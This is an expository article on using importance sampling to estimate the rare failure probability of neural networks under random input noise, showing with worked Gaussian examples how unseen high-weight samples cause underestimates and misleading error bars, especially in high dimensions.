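# Importance sampling for measuring neural-network robustness: how rare high-weight samples distort the estimate and how their effect is controlled

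## The failure probability of a network and the importance-sampling estimate of it

A neural network is robust to the extent that its output stays correct when its input changes slightly. An image classifier should still recognise a stop sign when the image is noisy, and an aircraft collision-avoidance network should not turn the aircraft the wrong way because a position reading is slightly off. Trained networks often lack this robustness. A change too small for a person to notice can make the output wrong, and an input changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

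Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts the ways of measuring robustness into four questions about the neighbourhood of an input: whether it contains an adversarial example, how far it can grow before one appears, which perturbation in it causes the largest error, and how likely a random perturbation is to cause a failure. For a good network, this failure probability may be one in a million or far less, which makes it hard to measure by testing random perturbations. Importance sampling is a statistical method that addresses this by drawing inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweighting the results to correct for the change in distribution. However, a few samples with very large weights can account for most of the true value, and a run that misses them gives an estimate that is too low.

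### Robustness as a probability

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave the first formal definition of this kind. It needs a trained network, a property function and a nominal distribution. The property function $s(x)$ turns the network's output on an input $x$ into a single number, which is at least 0 exactly when the network violates the property of interest. For a classifier with a score $z_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and with $c$ as the class of the unperturbed image, a natural choice is

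$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c}\,\bigl(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\bigr).$$

If $s(x) = -3$, the score for class $c$ is 3 higher than the next-highest score. At $s(x) = 0$ the two scores are equal, and above 0 the network predicts a different class. The inputs with $s(x) \ge 0$ form the failure region.

The nominal distribution, with density $f$, describes which inputs the network will meet. It might be uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some $\epsilon$, or it might be the original image plus Gaussian noise. The failure probability is the share of this distribution that lies in the failure region:

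$$p = P_{X \sim f}\bigl(s(X) \ge 0\bigr) = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\, f(x)\, dx,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nothing here depends on the network's architecture. The tester only has to evaluate $s$, which usually takes one forward pass. The definition has lasted: *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from the same margin and the same integral.

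As a simple example for the later formulas, suppose the noise around an image is Gaussian and the margin $s$ changes linearly with the input. Then only the noise along one direction affects $s$. Let $t$ be the noise in that direction, measured in standard deviations, and suppose the network fails when $t \ge 4.75$. The failure probability is then $p \approx 10^{-6}$.

### What formal verification settles instead

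Formal verification is the older approach, and it gives a yes-or-no answer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the problem in its usual form, which is to decide whether an output property holds for every input in an admissible set. In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample and either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the set, which testing individual inputs cannot do.

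Webb and colleagues criticised verification because a counterexample shows that the network can fail, but not whether failures fill a tenth of the neighbourhood or a billionth of it. They gave the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network almost certainly has some failing input, so finding one does little to help the manufacturer decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. They also objected that verification takes a lot of computation, since the general problem is NP-hard.

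Verification still takes a lot of computation in 2026, although verifiers have improved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on benchmark networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Parameter count is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle. The largest network is an image classifier, and some of its properties concern changes to a single pixel. The two vision transformers for image classification had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their proposers had cut layers and attention heads to make the hard-to-verify architecture manageable. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. *FocusBranch* (2026), an exact verifier for attacks that change a limited number of input entries, was tested on networks of up to thousands of neurons.

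A probability estimate needs only forward passes, so it can be computed for networks that are far too large to verify. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about cars and aircraft, noting that black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large systems. However, the estimate provides a statistical statement instead of a proof.

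### The cost of counting failures

The obvious way to estimate $p$ is naive Monte Carlo: draw $n$ inputs from the nominal distribution, count the failures and divide by $n$. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals $p$. Its spread is the trouble. Each draw contributes 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives the relative variance, $(1-p)/p$, and after $n$ draws the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by $p$) is

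$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. The tester can expect $np$ failures in $n$ draws, so this takes about $10^8$ draws at $p = 10^{-6}$ and about $10^{11}$ at $p = 10^{-9}$.

A relative error of 10% is a typical deviation, so a given estimate can be off by more. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, show that the relative variance divided by $\delta\varepsilon^2$ is always enough draws to bring the estimate within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For $p = 10^{-6}$, a 10% margin and 95% confidence, that is two billion draws. They also point out that with Gaussian inputs and a piecewise linear network, $p$ falls exponentially as the failure threshold rises, so the number of draws grows exponentially.

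A tester who only wants to show that $p$ lies below some limit $p_0$ needs fewer draws. If $p$ were $10^{-6}$ or more, three million draws would all miss the failure region less than 5% of the time, so three million draws without a failure support the claim that $p$ is below one in a million. Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of error to $2e^{-2np_0^2}$. Supporting the same claim with this bound would take almost two trillion draws, because it ignores how small a rare event's variance is. With either bound, a run without failures gives an upper limit on $p$ but no estimate of its value.

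Webb and colleagues encountered this problem on a network small enough to verify, which has six inputs and classifies whether the paths of two cars collide. Formal methods had already determined whether each of 500 properties could be violated, and 172 could. Naive Monte Carlo, with $10^{10}$ draws per property, found no violation for eight of the 172, so a tester relying on it would have declared those eight safe.

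Some robustness measurements avoid this problem. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) studied the failure rate averaged over a whole dataset and found that one noisy copy of each image was often enough to estimate it. Images the network often misclassifies under noise dominate the average, so large relative errors on images it rarely misclassifies have little effect. Rare-event methods become necessary for measuring the failure rate on a single input where failure is rare, or of a system that rarely fails on any input.

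### The importance-sampling estimate

Importance sampling replaces the nominal density $f$ with a proposal $q$, chosen so that failures are common under it. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral leaves $p$ unchanged:

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s(X) \ge 0\}\,w(X)\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

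The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. A failure that $q$ produces a thousand times as often as $f$ does counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the average over $n$ draws from $q$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) \ge 0\}\,w(x_i).$$

By the line above, each term has expected value $p$, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires $q$ to be positive wherever $f$ is positive and the network fails. Elsewhere $q$ may be zero, since inputs on which the network behaves properly add nothing to the sum. If $q$ is zero on part of the failure region, the estimate converges to $p$ minus the probability of that part.

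In the toy case, a sensible proposal is the same bell curve centred at $t = 4.75$, the edge of the failure region. Half of the draws now fail. The weight is $w(t) = \exp(4.75^2/2 - 4.75\,t)$, so no failing draw has a weight above about 0.0000126. The relative variance of a draw is about 5.4, compared with a million for naive Monte Carlo. About 540 draws therefore give a 10% error, where naive Monte Carlo needed $10^8$.

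How good can a proposal be? The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\int \frac{\bigl(f(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\} - p\,q(x)\bigr)^2}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

and it vanishes when the bracket is zero everywhere, that is, when

$$q^*(x) = \frac{f(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x) \ge 0\}}{p}.$$

This ideal proposal is the nominal distribution restricted to failures. Every draw from it fails and every weight equals $p$, so one sample would give the exact answer. Corso and colleagues note that nobody can write it down in practice, because its formula contains the unknown $p$ and the failure region of a black-box system is also unknown. Some algorithms can draw samples from $q^*$ without knowing $p$, but the samples alone do not supply the weights. Practical methods therefore use a proposal that resembles $q^*$ and has a computable density. Because $q(x)$ is in the denominator, a poor approximation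 does the most harm in parts of the failure region where $q$ assigns too little probability.

### Enclosing the failure region before sampling

One way to avoid leaving out part of the failure region is to enclose all of it first. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed this for a robustness property of their own, which they named probabilistic robustness. Other authors now use the name for the quantity $1 - p$ as well. Mangal and colleagues consider pairs of inputs drawn from a distribution $D$ over the whole input space. A network $g$ is probabilistically robust if

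$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}\bigl(\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le k\,\|x' - x\| \;\big|\; \|x' - x\| \le \delta\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The property holds when, among pairs of inputs no more than $\delta$ apart, all but a fraction $\epsilon$ have outputs that differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs. Webb and colleagues measure failure around one chosen input, whereas this property covers the whole input distribution, and a network either passes or fails at the level $\epsilon$. Conditioning on nearby pairs has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never within a small $\delta$ of each other, so the definition conditions on a rare event.

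Their algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, so a pair of inputs becomes a single input to the double network. It then works backwards from the forbidden outputs by abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a set too complicated to compute with a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. This produces polyhedra in input space that together contain every violating pair and some harmless ones. The algorithm samples inside each polyhedron, discards pairs more than $\delta$ apart, and uses the weighted share of violations to estimate the probability of failure there. It then adds the estimates and compares the total with $\epsilon$.

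The enclosure meets the coverage condition by construction, but the number of draws it saves depends on how tightly it fits the failure region. Suppose the polyhedra have nominal probability $10^{-4}$ and failures make up 1% of that, so that $p = 10^{-6}$. If the tester knows the polyhedra's probability and can draw from the nominal distribution inside them, about 10,000 draws give a 10% error. An enclosure that covers half of the input space reduces the number of draws by only a factor of two compared with naive Monte Carlo. Mangal and colleagues were still implementing the algorithm when they published and gave no measurements, so the paper does not show how tight the polyhedra would be for a network of useful size.

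### Attackers do not sample at random

The main objection to measuring robustness by failure probability is that an attacker searches for a failing input, often by following the network's gradients, rather than drawing inputs from the nominal distribution, and needs to find only one. Robustness to random perturbations and robustness to attack can differ almost completely. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models, including a ResNet-18 image classifier with standard training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier kept the right label on 97.64% of random perturbations of up to about 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, a strong standard suite of attacks.

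Webb and colleagues concede that failing inputs can occupy a region too improbable for their method to detect, or one with a nominal probability of exactly zero, and that an attacker may still find them. They answer that many failures involve no attacker. Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where the noise comes from imperfect equipment. One network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fail under noise on the rest. Another might withstand 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstand every perturbation on fewer than 80% of scans. The second network is better for patients, but a worst-case score ranks it lower. They present their measure as a complement to the worst-case one. Zhao distinguishes security, where worst cases matter, from safety, where engineers already use quantities such as the probability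 that an emergency shutdown system fails when needed.

The failure probability can also separate networks that a worst-case test scores as equal. Zhang and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 on images with random noise added. Like the network with standard training, it scored zero under AutoAttack, but with random perturbations of up to 0.12 per pixel it kept the right label 70.48% of the time, against 47.07% for the standard network. A low failure probability does not indicate resistance to attack. Training on adversarial examples improved both measures but lowered accuracy on clean images. PRBench draws only 100 perturbations per image, so it compares networks by their frequent failures and cannot show whether the same ranking would hold for failures of one in a million.

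The failure probability depends on the nominal distribution, which somebody has to choose. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the network and the size of the perturbations fixed and varied the noise distribution. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 failed 0.7% of the time with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel. With noise distributions optimised to cause errors, it failed between 5% and 13.5% of the time, according to what the noise was allowed to depend on. A gradient attack succeeded on about 94% of images. The paper also proves that the least favourable distribution gives a robustness score between the worst-case score and the score under any fixed noise in the permitted set. If that set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation, as an attacker in effect does, the least favourable score equals the worst-case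 one.

A failure probability of $10^{-6}$, even an exact one, does not guarantee that the network has no failing inputs or measure how close the nearest one lies. It applies only to the kind of noise for which it was computed. Nor does it guarantee the safety of the car or scanner that uses the network, which, as Zhao stresses, also depends on backups and human oversight. An estimate of zero guarantees even less, because the proposal may seldom have sampled the regions where the network fails. A single observed failure, however, proves that the property can be violated.

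## How a few high-weight samples distort the estimate

In the toy case above, the network failed on one side only, so a proposal centred at the edge of the failure region covered all the failures that mattered to the estimate. In a real network, noise in opposite directions may push an image towards different wrong classes. A proposal aimed at only one of these failure regions can give a wrong estimate with a small reported error. A two-sided version of the toy case, which can be computed exactly, shows how this happens.

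### A failure region in two parts

As before, only the noise $x$ in one direction matters, and it nominally follows the standard normal distribution, $N(0,1)$. The network now fails when $x \ge 3$ or $x \le -3.2$. The right-hand failure region has probability 0.00135 and the left-hand region 0.00069, so the total failure probability is $p = 0.00204$, and the left-hand region accounts for 34% of it. Failures this common do not require importance sampling, but they make the comparison with naive Monte Carlo easy to check.

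A tester who searches for failures will probably settle on $x = 3$, the most likely failure point, meaning the point in the failure region with the highest nominal density. The natural proposal is then $N(3,1)$, the same bell curve centred at 3. The importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}} = e^{4.5 - 3x}.$$

Half of the draws land at 3 or above, where no weight exceeds $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$. A draw lands in the left-hand part only if it falls at least 6.2 standard deviations below the centre of the proposal, which has probability $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$. Such draws have weights of at least $e^{14.1}$, or about 1.33 million, and 2.4 million on average. This is under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives part of the failure region far less probability than its share of $p$ requires.

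Now take a run of 10,000 draws. The chance that any of them lands on the left is about one in 350,000, so the tester almost certainly sees only right-hand failures, about 5,000 of them, and reports roughly 0.00135. The standard error comes from the same draws. To find its usual value, note that

$$\frac{f(x)^2}{q(x)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2 + (x-3)^2/2} = e^{9}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x+3)^2/2}.$$

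The mean square of the contributions from any set of inputs is therefore $e^9 \approx 8103$ times the probability of that set under $N(-3,1)$, the mirror image of the proposal. For the right-hand part, this is $8103 \times 9.87 \times 10^{-10} \approx 8.0 \times 10^{-6}$, or 4.39 times the square of 0.00135. Subtracting 1 gives an apparent relative variance of 3.39. After 10,000 draws, the apparent standard error is $\sqrt{3.39/10{,}000}$, or 1.8% of the estimate. The tester's 95% interval runs from about 0.00130 to 0.00140, but the true value is 28 standard errors above the estimate.

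The true variance includes the left-hand part, whose probability under $N(-3,1)$ is 0.42:

$$\frac{8103 \times 0.4207}{0.002037^2} \approx \frac{3409}{4.15 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{8}.$$

Naive Monte Carlo has a relative variance of 490. The relative variance under the proposal $N(3,1)$ is 1.7 million times as large, so a 10% standard error would take 82 billion draws from the proposal, compared with 49,000 naive draws.

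Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this behaviour is general. They consider failures at $x \ge \gamma$ or $x \le -k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred at $\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma = 3$ and $k \approx 1.07$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially, the estimate settles near the probability of the right-hand part alone, and the relative variance computed from the sample stays roughly proportional to $\gamma$, so the estimate appears to have converged.

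The size of the shortfall depends on how much of the failure probability the proposal misses. If the left-hand part began at $-2.7$ instead of $-3.2$, it would hold 72% of $p$, and a tester who found the failures at 3 first would report little more than a quarter of the true value. Bai and colleagues describe the same problem for the failure regions of neural networks. When two separate parts are nearly the same distance from the centre of the nominal distribution and the proposal covers only one, an occasional draw from the other can have an enormous weight.

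### Unbiased, and usually too low

The importance-sampling estimate is still unbiased. When one of the 10,000 draws lands on the left, it adds 243 on average to the estimate, even though the probability being estimated cannot exceed 1. Such a run has probability $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one in 350,000, so these runs contribute $243 \times 2.8 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.00069$ to the average over all possible runs. This is the part of $p$ that the other runs miss.

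Taking more draws helps only when the number is very large. With a million draws, the chance of seeing a left-hand failure is still only one in 3,500, and a single one would add at least 1.33 to the estimate. With 100 million draws, 97% of runs still give an estimate of about 0.00135. The tester begins to see left-hand failures routinely only with several billion draws.

The distribution of estimates is therefore strongly skewed to the right. The skew has this direction because an importance-sampling estimate is never negative and averages $p$, which limits how often it can be far too high. It can be ten times too high in at most a tenth of runs, and a thousand times too high in at most a thousandth, but it can be ten times too low in almost every run and still be unbiased.

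Choi and Glynn (2025) analyse this underestimation mathematically in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. They study averages of many independent random terms, where the event becomes rarer and the number of samples grows exponentially as the number of terms increases. If there are too few samples for the chosen proposal, the estimator either finds no failures or in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event, which contains only the failures that the proposal can reach with that many draws. This smaller event can only expand as the sample grows, so on a logarithmic scale the estimate rises towards $p$ from below. In the two-sided example, 10,000 draws from $N(3,1)$ seldom go more than about four standard deviations from 3, so the tester actually measures the probability of $x \ge 3$.

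The skew also makes it hard to compare estimators by experiment. The usual measure is the mean squared relative error over repeated runs. For the example with 10,000 draws, its exact value is the relative variance divided by 10,000, or about 82,000. But nearly every run gives an estimate that is 34% too low, which is a squared relative error of about 0.11, so a tester who repeated the experiment a thousand times would almost certainly measure a mean of about 0.11.

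Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, when estimating how often language models produce rare outputs. An underestimate can contribute at most 1 to the squared relative error, whereas an estimate 100 times too high contributes 9,801. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on whether a few extreme runs happen to occur. They instead measure each run's error in orders of magnitude and report the 95th percentile across runs. The example scores about 0.18 on this measure, which fairly describes the error a tester would normally get. The measure deliberately excludes the worst 5% of runs, so it suits someone who wants the right order of magnitude and can tolerate an occasional wildly wrong estimate.

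A proposal can also be usable even though its variance is huge. If the left-hand part of the example is moved out to $x \le -6$, it contributes less than a millionth of $p$. The true relative variance under $N(3,1)$ is still about 6 million, against 740 for naive Monte Carlo, because a draw at $-6$ would have a weight of about 6 billion. The probability of such a draw is around $10^{-19}$, so no tester will ever see one. In practice, the estimate is within about 2% of the right answer after 10,000 draws, while naive Monte Carlo would be off by 27%. Choi and Glynn use a case of this kind, with one side twice as far away as the other, to argue that variance alone cannot show which of two estimators is better.

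They add that the answer can depend on the number of samples and the accuracy required. In the original example, with its left-hand part at $-3.2$, naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 draws finds two failures on average and none in 13% of runs, and its standard error is 70%. Importance sampling is closer, with an estimate that is consistently 34% too low. Beyond about 4,300 draws, the naive standard error drops below 34%, and naive Monte Carlo becomes the better choice. The biggest difference is that naive Monte Carlo's reported uncertainty reflects its actual error. A naive run of 10,000 draws finds about 20 failures, seven of them on the left, and gives an accurate uncertainty of 22%.

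### The counterexamples of Glasserman and Wang

The proposal $N(3,1)$ follows a standard recipe from large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast the probability of an event falls as the event becomes rarer. The recipe is to find the most likely way for the event to happen and shift the proposal there. For many problems this reduces the variance by orders of magnitude.

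In the classic paper *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed problems in which this recipe provably gives poor estimators. As the event becomes rarer, the variance in some of these problems falls more slowly than the naive estimator's, while in others it rises or is infinite. In all of them, the rare event can happen in more than one way.

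The two-sided example can reproduce the first two kinds of failure. Double both distances, so that the network fails at $x \ge 6$ or $x \le -6.4$, and centre the proposal at 6. The failure probability drops from 0.002 to about $10^{-9}$, but the mean squared contribution rises from 3,409 to $1.5 \times 10^{15}$, and the relative variance reaches about $10^{33}$. More generally, let the left edge lie $k$ times as far out as the right edge, with $k$ at least 1, and let both move outwards together. Up to slowly changing factors, the mean squared contribution of the left-hand part is

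$$e^{\gamma^2}\cdot e^{-(k-1)^2\gamma^2/2}.$$

This grows with $\gamma$ when $k$ is below about 2.41. Between 2.41 and 2.73 it shrinks, but more slowly than the variance of naive Monte Carlo, which falls like $e^{-\gamma^2/2}$. Between 2.73 and 3 the proposal has lower variance than naive Monte Carlo, but its relative variance still grows exponentially. The neglected part stops causing this growth only when the left edge is more than three times as far away as the right edge.

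These thresholds are already far out. Doubling the distances cuts the left-hand part's share of $p$ from 34% to 7%, and further doublings soon make it negligible. An analysis that keeps only the leading term can therefore ignore the left-hand part when approximating the probability. The recipe goes wrong on the variance, which depends on the squares of the weights and is dominated by the left-hand part. Glasserman and Wang's remedy was to give explicit weight to the less likely paths, an idea that later methods use in their mixture proposals. Ten years later, *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) still treated the counterexamples as the problem to solve.

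### Finding more failures can make the estimate worse

Arief and colleagues warn that a proposal can produce failures at a higher rate than naive Monte Carlo without giving a better estimate. An extreme case illustrates this even without a second region.

Suppose the network fails only at $x \ge 3$, and a search has moved the centre of the proposal too far, to 8. Almost every draw is now a failure. But 98% of the failure probability lies between 3 and 4, and a draw from $N(8,1)$ falls below 4 only about three times in 100,000. In 97% of runs of 1,000 draws, no draw falls below 4. The estimates from these runs average 0.00003, while the true value is 0.00135. The relative variance is about 650,000, compared with 740 for naive Monte Carlo, which would have found one or two failures in the same number of draws.

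Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two things a proposal has to do. Let $r$ be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure. Let $q_F$ be the proposal restricted to failures, and let $q^*$ be the nominal distribution restricted to failures, which is the ideal proposal from earlier. On the failure region $f = p\,q^*$ and $q = r\,q_F$, so the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p}{r}\cdot\frac{q^*(x)}{q_F(x)}.$$

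The factor $p/r$ is the same for every failure. All the variation comes from the ratio $q^*/q_F$, which is constant only if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. The chi-square divergence measures how far the ratio strays from 1:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q_F}\left[\left(\frac{q^*(X)}{q_F(X)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

A draw fails with probability $r$, so its mean squared contribution is $r\,(p/r)^2(1+\chi^2)$. Subtracting $p^2$ and dividing by the number of draws $N$ gives the variance of the estimate:

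$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Yang and colleagues name the two terms event scarcity and weight dispersion. Scarcity is large when the proposal seldom produces a failure. Dispersion is large when the proposal spreads its failures over the region in the wrong proportions. Their sum is the relative variance, and its make-up differs greatly between proposals for the two-sided example:

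| Proposal | Draws that fail | Scarcity | Dispersion | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$, naive Monte Carlo | 0.2% | 490 | 0 | 490 |
| $N(0,4)$, twice the standard deviation | 12% | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| $N(3,1)$, centred on the right-hand edge | 50% | 1 | 820 million | 820 million |

Scarcity is the only problem with naive Monte Carlo, because its failures already occur in the right proportions. Centring the proposal at 3 cuts scarcity from 490 to 1 but makes the dispersion enormous. The wide proposal produces only a quarter as many failures as the centred one, but they fall on both sides, and it needs about a thirtieth as many draws as naive Monte Carlo.

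Once half of the draws fail, raising the failure rate further helps little. If $\chi^2$ stayed the same and dispersion were large, going from half of the draws failing to all of them would cut the variance by only slightly more than half. Covering every part of the failure region matters far more. If a part holds a share $a$ of $p$ and a draw from the proposal lands in it with probability $b$, that part adds at least $a^2/b$ to the mean squared contribution divided by $p^2$. For the left-hand part of the example, this is $0.337^2 / (2.8 \times 10^{-10})$, or about 400 million, which is about half of the total. The other half comes from differences among the left-hand weights. Even a part with 1% of the failure probability adds at least 10,000 if only one draw in 100 million lands there.

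The dispersion of the weights is hardest to measure when it is largest. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region. Most batches of samples contain nothing from the other side, so the chi-square value computed from them is far below the true value. In the two-sided example, $\chi^2$ is 410 million, but a typical run of 10,000 draws would give an estimate of 1.2.

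### Weights in many dimensions

The wide proposal in the table covers both sides without requiring knowledge of where the failures are, but it works only because the noise has one direction. An image has hundreds or thousands of directions, and widening the noise in all of them at once makes the weights unmanageable.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a closed formula for the mean squared weight between two Gaussian distributions. Suppose the nominal distribution is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, $N(0, I)$, and the proposal multiplies the standard deviation by $s$ and shifts the centre by a vector $m$. Then

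$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = \left(\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2-1}}\right)^{d}\exp\left(\frac{\|m\|^2}{2s^2-1}\right) \quad \text{if } s^2 > \tfrac12,$$

and the mean squared weight is infinite otherwise. Since the average weight over all draws is always 1, a value close to 1 means that the weights are nearly equal.

With no shift, only the bracket remains, and it is raised to the power of the number of dimensions because the weight has one factor per dimension. At $s = 1.1$, noise just 10% stronger than nominal, the bracket is 1.0154, so a single dimension has little effect. But the product is about $1.6 \times 10^5$ for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image. The doubled standard deviation that worked so well in one dimension would give about $10^{140}$ on MNIST.

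Such a small change matters so much because Gaussian vectors in high dimensions nearly all have about the same length. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, nominal noise has a length near 28, give or take 0.7, and the slightly stronger proposal noise has a length near 30.8, give or take 0.8. Only about one proposal draw in 7,000 is as short as a typical nominal one. In 3,072 dimensions, the lengths cluster near 55 and 61, and the fraction falls to about two in ten trillion. The typical weight on MNIST is around 0.0005, and rare short vectors with very large weights bring the average up to 1. The two-sided example showed the same distortion, but there a second failure region caused it.

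Weaker noise is even more dangerous. At $s = 0.9$ the mean squared weight on MNIST is about $4 \times 10^9$, and when $s^2$ is one half or less it is infinite even in one dimension, because the proposal's density falls off too quickly relative to the nominal one. The sample variance from any run is still finite, so it does not directly show that the mean squared weight is infinite.

These figures average over all inputs, whereas the error of the estimate depends only on the weights of failures. If whether the network fails depends on the direction of the noise but not on its strength, stronger noise finds no additional failures, and the mean squared contribution is the naive one multiplied by the full factor above. In the earlier single-sided toy case, with its failure threshold of 4.75, strengthening the noise by 10% only in the direction that causes failures makes the estimate about 7.5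 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo. Each additional direction in which the noise is strengthened divides that efficiency by 1.0154. After about 130 such directions the gain is gone, and with all 784 pixels the estimate is about 20,000 times less efficient than naive Monte Carlo.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang describe the same problem in a different use of importance sampling, where data update a prior distribution. Users normally rescale these weights to add up to 1. Earlier work showed that, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, the largest weight then approaches 1 and a single sample determines the result. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also note that a problem with millions of parameters may have a much smaller effective dimension, because most of the parameters matter little. The toy case has an effective dimension of one, but a proposal benefits from this only if it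 leaves the other directions unchanged.

Shifting only the centre ($s = 1$) reduces the formula to $\exp(\|m\|^2)$, which doesn't depend on the dimension $d$. A shift of length 3 therefore gives $e^9 \approx 8103$ for an image of any size, as in the two-sided example. This value is an average over all inputs. The large weights lie on the side away from the shift, so they barely affect the estimate when all failures lie on the near side. In the single-sided case, the formula gives about 6 billion for a shift of 4.75, but the relative variance of the failure estimate was only 5.4.

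The length of the shift can still depend on the number of pixels. Moving every pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a length of 2.8 on MNIST, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2,500. On CIFAR-10 the length is 5.5 and the factor is about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Language models have a similar problem as texts get longer. Yang and colleagues explain that the weight of an output is a product of one probability ratio per token, the word or word fragment the model produces at each step.

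A shift also covers only one side of the failure region, which can have many sides in high dimensions. Suppose a network fails whenever the noise reaches 4.75 in any of ten perpendicular directions, and the tester centres the proposal on the failure boundary in one of them. The true failure probability is about $10^{-5}$, but a typical run of 10,000 draws gives an estimate of $10^{-6}$, with an apparent standard error of 2.3%. About one run in eleven contains a failure in one of the other nine directions, but this rarely corrects the estimate because such a draw usually has a weight of about 0.00001. The average weight of these draws is 1, but nearly all of that average comes from draws in which the noise has also moved far back against the shift.

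## How many samples are needed and what the diagnostics miss

The relative variance can greatly overstate how many draws a proposal needs, as it did when the left-hand part of the two-sided example began at −6. A more useful rule would ignore parts of the failure region that hold almost none of $p$ but count a part that holds a third of it. The tester would also like to be able to tell from the draws alone whether a run was long enough.

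### The exponential of the divergence

It helps to measure each failure's weight against $p$. Let

$$\ell(x) = \frac{w(x)}{p} = \frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $q^*$ is again the nominal distribution restricted to failures. A failing draw at $x$ adds $\ell(x)/n$ to the ratio $\hat p/p$. If $\ell(x) = n$, that one draw adds the whole of $p$ to the estimate. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the proposal to $q^*$ is the average logarithm of this relative weight over true failures:

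$$D = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim q^*}\bigl[\log \ell(X)\bigr].$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that under a certain condition about $e^D$ draws are both necessary and sufficient. For rare events, their theorem gives an upper bound on the error when $n = e^{D+t}$ with $t \ge 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat p}{p} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{q^*}\bigl(\log \ell(X) > D + t/2\bigr)}.$$

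When $n = e^{D-t}$, it limits the chance of getting a large enough estimate. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\left(\frac{\hat p}{p} \ge 1 - \delta\right) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P_{q^*}\bigl(\log \ell(X) \le D - t/2\bigr)}{1-\delta}.$$

So a run of many more than $e^D$ samples is accurate if few failures have log-weights far above $D$. A much shorter run almost always gives too low an estimate if few failures have log-weights far below $D$. The rule therefore works only if the log-weights of true failures cluster around $D$, with a spread that is small compared with $D$. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that this is fairly common in large systems. In their simplest examples, the log-weight is a sum of many independent terms.

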